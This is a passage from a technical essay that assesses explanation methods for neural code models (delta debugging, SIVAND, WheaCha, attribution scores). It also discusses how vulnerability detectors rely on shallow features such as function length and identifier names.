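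The results for models trained and tested on pairs do not have this problem, because each function and its patch were either both in the training set or both in the test set. Without reasoning, those models were right 55.6% to 58.3% of the time. About 56% of the functions in the paired dataset are vulnerable, so calling every function vulnerable would have been right about as often. Labeling errors may explain part of this, since Huang and colleagues can say only that more than half of the labels in their source datasets are accurate.

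They also made changes that do not affect what a program does, such as renaming functions or adding code that never runs. These changes lowered F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, by 3.9 to 7.2 points without reasoning and by at most about 1.1 with it. Even the reasoning models often misread the order in which code runs or invented behaviour for library functions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found almost no errors about local program structure in the language models it studied and attributed their mistakes to poor judgement, so misreading code may be a weakness of particular models.

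These results support the suspicion that many detectors respond to something other than the bug. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies function length as one such feature in four smaller code models. On the PrimeVul dataset, all four gave the fixed version of a function a higher probability of being vulnerable than the unfixed version in more than half of the pairs, mainly because of length. Longer functions are more often vulnerable in the training data, and 81.1% of fixes there make a function longer. When Bian and colleagues added wordless comments to an unfixed function to match the length of the added code, the probability from one of the models, CodeBERT, rose past the alarm threshold.

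A subset of tokens cannot show that a model relies on length. Rabin and colleagues warned that reduction would reveal little about a model that used the number of lines. For example, if a detector flagged every function with more than 300 tokens and no others, delta debugging would reduce a flagged function to 301 tokens. Removing any one of them would change the prediction, but none would matter more than the tokens already deleted.

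## Requiring that removal changes a code model's prediction

Delta debugging can also mislead when the evidence does lie in particular tokens. Wang, Gao and Wang (2021), in *Demystifying Code Summarization Models*, argue that a fragment may preserve a prediction that hardly depends on it. A later version of their paper gives the example of a Java method that adds an item to a list and then logs the event. A graph network called seq-GNN correctly predicts the method's name, `addItem`, from the method's body. The statement `log("Add item;")` alone is enough for this prediction, but deleting it from the full method leaves the prediction unchanged. Someone who saw only the log statement would learn little about what could change the prediction.

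### Wheat and chaff

Wang and colleagues therefore require an explanation to pass the removal test too. They call the part of a program that explains a prediction the wheat and the rest the chaff, which gave the method its later name, WheaCha. For a model *M* and a program *P*, the wheat *W* must meet four conditions:

1. *W* is part of *P*.
2. *W* is sufficient, so *M*(*W*) = *M*(*P*).
3. *W* is necessary, so *M*(*P* without *W*) ≠ *M*(*P*).
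4. *W* is minimum, so nothing that meets the first three conditions has fewer tokens.

The wheat can be larger than the smallest sufficient subset, because it also has to be necessary. In the example, the wheat is `mItems.add()`, the call that puts the item in the list.

A code fragment on its own often breaks the grammar, so the method fills the gaps with words absent from the model's training data. In another example, code2seq predicts the name `handleMessage`, and the explanation includes the field name `what`. Since `what` alone is not a valid statement, the researchers placed it in six constructions, such as a loop condition and a function call. They count such a fragment as sufficient only if the prediction stays the same in every version, which is a small-scale form of robust sufficiency.

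Wang and colleagues prove that every prediction has wheat. Their proof starts from the whole body of the program, which they take to be both sufficient and necessary, and shrinks it until nothing smaller qualifies. The proof therefore assumes that emptying the body changes the prediction. If a vulnerability detector classifies an empty function as safe, this assumption fails for every function it classifies as safe.

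### Reduce and Mutate

The search first looks for the right statements and then for the right tokens within them:

1. *Reduce* tests each statement alone, then every pair, then every triple, and so on. It checks both sufficiency and necessity. It stops at the first size for which any fragment passes, and keeps all the passing fragments of that size.
2. *Mutate* tries to delete each token in those fragments. If a deletion fails, it tries replacing the token with an unknown word. It keeps a change only if both conditions still hold, and repeats the process until no change is possible.

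In the `addItem` method, the first three statements fail the sufficiency test. The fourth, `mItems.add(position, genItem());`, passes both tests. The last, a log statement, fails the necessity test. Mutate cannot delete or replace `mItems` or `add`, but it can delete both arguments, which leaves `mItems.add()`.

Replacing tokens can reveal what deleting them would miss. If the prediction stays the same when `foo.bar` becomes `foo.` followed by an unknown word, but changes when it becomes `foo` alone, then the prediction needs some field of `foo` but not `bar` in particular.

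Reduce takes exponential time in the worst case. But in more than a million programs, it never needed a fragment of more than three statements, and the whole search took between 7.5 and 20 seconds per program on average.

### Where delta debugging gets stuck

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran delta debugging with the same two conditions. On the `addItem` method, it stopped at `size(); return; mItems.add(position);`, which contains the wheat and three unnecessary tokens.

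| Tokens kept | Does seq-GNN still predict `addItem`? |
|---|---|
| size, return, mItems, add, position | yes |
| return, mItems, add, position | no |
| size, mItems, add, position | no |
| size, return, mItems, add | no |
| mItems, add | yes |

Deleting any one of the five tokens changes the prediction, so delta debugging cannot reach the two-token subset. As in the invented review "brilliant, hardly flawed", a 1-minimal subset contains a smaller sufficient one, but here the model is a trained network. Across the test programs, delta debugging found a longer fragment than WheaCha more than 91% of the time and never found a shorter one.

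These results also cast doubt on the wheat. The call `mItems.add()` is sufficient alone, but not alongside `size();` and `return;`. The full method contains both of these, so something else in it must help support the prediction. In the five-token fragment, `position` provides that support, although Mutate discarded it.

The log statement has a similar weakness. It is sufficient alone, but removing `mItems.add()` from the full method changes the prediction even though the log statement remains. A stricter sufficiency test that surrounded the log statement with the method's other code could therefore have rejected it without testing necessity.

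### What the models' wheat contains

Wang and colleagues applied the method to four models. Two predict the names of Java methods, GGNN finds misused variables in C# code, and CodeBERT writes short descriptions of Java code. The ranges in the table cover three datasets.

| Model | Average tokens in the wheat | Average tokens with delta debugging | Wheat consisting only of names |
|---|---|---|---|
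| code2vec | 8.53–9.91 | 14.21–17.13 | 50–59% |
| seq-GNN | 5.66–6.79 | 10.04–14.84 | 64–78% |
| GGNN | 6.81 | 14.22 | 53% |
| CodeBERT | 6.78 | 13.63 | 49% |

In one method called `sort`, the wheat in the body was the variable name `swapped`. Most of the remaining wheat was simple syntax, such as `while (!done)` in a method called `checkDone`. The two graph networks, seq-GNN and GGNN, also receive information about how values pass between variables, but the wheat depended on it in at most 2.65% of programs.

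Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on names and simple syntax. Rabin and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion from fragments that were only sufficient, so the added condition changed individual explanations more than the overall conclusion. The definition also makes this result more likely, because a search for the smallest qualifying fragment will return a small one if it exists, even when the model also uses other code.

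To test whether the search finds the smallest answer, Wang and colleagues spent almost three months exhaustively checking 79,208 explanations and never found a smaller one. They checked code2vec, seq-GNN and two other models that predict method names, but not GGNN or CodeBERT, and chose methods with few tokens or small wheat. At the speed they report, their 20 graphics processors could test about 20 million fragments per method in that time, roughly the number of subsets of 24 tokens. The result is strong evidence that the search works on short methods, but it cannot show that the definition identifies what a model used.

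The necessity condition may also be easier to satisfy than it seems. A model that predicts method names chooses among a huge number of labels, so even a change from `addItem` to `insertItem` counts as a different prediction. Some of these models also change their predictions after trivial edits. When researchers replaced `n * f(n-1)` with `f(n-1) * n`, code2vec switched from the correct name, "factorial", to a wrong one and became more confident. For such a model, we need to know how often removing a random piece of code of the same size also changes the prediction.

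### The retraining test

Wang and colleagues recognise that their fragments differ from the programs in the training data. Retraining alone, as in ROAR, would leave them explaining a different model, so they also checked whether the explanations stayed the same:

1. They generated fragments of the training programs similar to those the search would try.
2. Two people judged whether each fragment fitted the original program's label. If both agreed that it did, the fragment kept the label. Otherwise it received a new label that occurred nowhere in the original data.
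3. They trained new models on the original programs plus equal numbers of accepted and rejected fragments.
4. They explained predictions on test programs with the old and new models and compared the results.

The table shows how often the explanation was identical before and after retraining.

| Model and dataset | Wheat | SIVAND |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 92.5% | 46.2% |
| code2vec, Java-med | 96.8% | 37.8% |
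| seq-GNN, Java-small | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| seq-GNN, Java-med | 97.3% | 41.2% |
| GGNN | 93.9% | 38.4% |
| CodeBERT | 96.5% | 41.9% |

Wang and colleagues infer that the wheat is valid despite the distribution shift and that SIVAND is "fundamentally flawed" in this respect. The high agreement suggests that the wheat rarely depends on quirks that this retraining removes. But a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A method that always highlighted the token most similar to the predicted name would be just as stable, whatever the model had learned. Two kinds of heat map failed Adebayo and colleagues' test because the maps hardly changed when the network changed.

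SIVAND's instability may also come from its dependence on the order of deletions. A slight difference between two models can lead it to different fragments even if both fragments are sufficient for both models. A fairer test would be whether the old fragment still preserves the new model's prediction. Researchers could also retrain the model with a different random seed and no added fragments. If SIVAND's explanations changed just as often, unfamiliar inputs would not be the main cause of the instability.

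### Who decided which fragments made sense

The labels in the retraining test probably favoured the wheat. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to judge by intuition whether a fragment matched its label, and gave `mItems.add()` with the label `addItem` as an example to accept. The new models therefore learned to predict names from fragments that people found sensible and not to predict them from fragments that looked unrelated. This would tend to preserve plausible explanations and disrupt odd ones, including many of SIVAND's.

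The fragments also came from Reduce and from random changes similar to those in Mutate. Wang and colleagues consider them close enough to SIVAND's fragments for a fair comparison, but the retraining must have prepared the models better for their method's queries than for SIVAND's.

However, at least half of the wheat in most of these experiments consisted only of names, and an annotator might well reject `swapped` as an implementation of `sort`. In that case, the training would also have worked against some of the wheat, yet almost all of it remained.

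The number of labels raises a separate concern about their quality. The researchers added about 1.9 million fragments across the four datasets. Each fragment needed two judgements, so the 542 students and developers who shared the work must have made more than 7,000 each on average.

Hase and colleagues kept the original label for every masked text, which makes some of the labels wrong. Asking people to label the masked texts avoids some of these errors, but the labels then depend on what those people think should count as evidence. Neither procedure shows how the original model would have treated the fragments if they had been familiar to it.

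Wang and colleagues suggest that the wheat was stable because the models learn only local patterns, which small fragments already resemble. If that is right, many of SIVAND's fragments should resemble those patterns too, and SIVAND's instability needs another explanation.

### Comparing the wheat with attribution scores

Wang and colleagues also tested whether scoring methods find the wheat. They counted the programs in which the highest-scoring tokens included all of the wheat. The ranges cover the four models.

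| Share of tokens highlighted | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7–8.2% | 4.4–6.2% | 38.2–52.5% |
| 50% | 9.2–13.9% | 6.4–15.7% | 51.3–62.5% |
| 90% | 23.2–29.5% | 55.2–73.6% | 60.1–69.2% |

Concluding from this that integrated gradients and SHAP are unfaithful would be circular, because the test takes the wheat as the correct answer. Neither method was designed to find the smallest fragment that is both sufficient and necessary, and Wang and colleagues say the result is expected because the criteria differ. The methods also differ in masking, since integrated gradients and SHAP measured importance against embeddings of zeros, while the wheat search deletes tokens or inserts unknown words.

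A random 90% of a program's tokens would include all of an eight-token explanation about 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). Integrated gradients did worse than chance at this level, so it often ranked at least one token of the wheat in the lowest tenth. At the 10% level, however, all three methods did far better than chance.

The source of these figures is unclear for GGNN and CodeBERT. Wang and colleagues say they used only the 79,208 programs with exhaustively checked wheat, but that check did not cover either model.

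The tokens with the highest attention also partly overlap with those SIVAND keeps. Rabin and colleagues found that they included 64% of the tokens in the reduced programs for Code2Vec, 73% for Code2Seq and 86% for the Transformer. Three methods with different criteria select some of the same tokens, but this does not establish that the model relied on them.

*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used a standard that does not depend on the definition of wheat. It tested ten explanation methods on vulnerability detectors and checked whether the methods highlighted the vulnerable lines. All ten had poor accuracy. However, this standard can penalize faithful explanations, because if a detector ignored the bug, a faithful explanation should leave the vulnerable lines out.

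The 2023 version of the WheaCha work reports a more useful comparison, in which participants tried to identify defective models, such as ones trained on mislabelled data. They were far more accurate using the wheat than using explanations from SIVAND, integrated gradients, SHAP or a method that looks for changes that alter the prediction. Since the researchers knew which models were defective, this result does not depend on treating the wheat as correct. It shows that the explanations can help people find faults, but not that each explanation is faithful.

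In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues tested a different use of the wheat. For a given prediction, they retrieved the methods in the training set with the most similar wheat and compared them with the methods that were most similar overall. On a five-point scale, 32 data scientists rated the methods with similar wheat 3.9 for insight into how the models work, and the methods that were most similar overall 1.8. They were less positive about using a model with these explanations (3.1 against 1.2). Some said that even an accurate explanation was not very helpful if the model seemed to rely on almost random features of the text.

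### When two pieces of code support the same name

The necessity condition can make an explanation harder to read when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a method contains the calls `items.add(x)` and `queue.add(x)`, and a model predicts `addItem` if either call is present with both of its names intact. Each call is sufficient but neither is necessary, so Reduce rejects each statement on its own and returns the pair.

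Mutate can then shorten one of the two calls. Sufficiency requires one intact call, but removing a single name from the other is enough for necessity. The wheat could therefore be `items.add` and a stray `add` from the second call. A reader would probably think the first call mattered more, although the model treats the two alike.

SIVAND would instead return only one of the two calls. That correctly shows how little code the model needs, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which edit would change the prediction. The wheat is more useful to that developer, since removing all of it is certain to change the prediction. Listing the two calls separately would also show that one is enough for the model to make the prediction.

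### Replies and later work

Rabin and colleagues did not answer this criticism in their follow-up on syntax-guided reduction. They cite Wang and colleagues in one sentence, for a method that finds key features in valid programs, and do not discuss necessity. In their original SIVAND paper, they do distinguish their aim from that of attribution methods, which look for the most informative part of an input without assuming that the rest could be removed. If SIVAND is meant only to show how little of the input is enough, the log statement is a correct result. But they also write that SIVAND exposes "the most significant input features", and sufficiency does not justify that claim.

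The closest thing to a reply is Rabin and colleagues' renaming experiment. Renaming a key variable changed the prediction for a full program in at most 38% of cases, while renaming variables in the reduced programs changed it in 31% to 65% of cases. The names that survive reduction therefore matter to the full programs, but less than they do to the reduced programs. We would expect this if other code in the full program supports the same prediction, and it gives some support to Wang and colleagues' objection.

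Another approach drops the sufficiency requirement and looks only for changes that alter the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) uses a language model to replace tokens with plausible alternatives, so that the altered program still resembles the training data. The researchers tested the method on three models at Facebook, including one that predicts whether a change will make software slower. Replacing tokens avoids the broken code that deletion produces, but the new tokens can introduce evidence that affects the prediction. If replacing `add` with `remove` changes the predicted name, the cause could be the loss of `add` or the presence of `remove`.

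Later work on language models has often used sufficiency alone. For example, the greedy method that Khati and colleagues took from Vafa and colleagues never tests what happens without the selected tokens. Khati and colleagues found that single tokens gave weak, noisy evidence, with a median probability below 0.012.

Passing both kinds of test may not be enough. Sun regards keeping and removing tokens as specific diagnostic tests that should be read alongside other evidence. In one of Sun's studies, highlighted tokens that scored well for faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the context it was given.

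The largest model in the published WheaCha experiments is CodeBERT, which is very small by current standards. Larger models may combine evidence from many more places, and Reduce is fast only if a few statements are enough. A method with 30 statements has 4,060 possible triples, but a file with 1,000 statements has about 166 million, and each triple could require two runs of the model.
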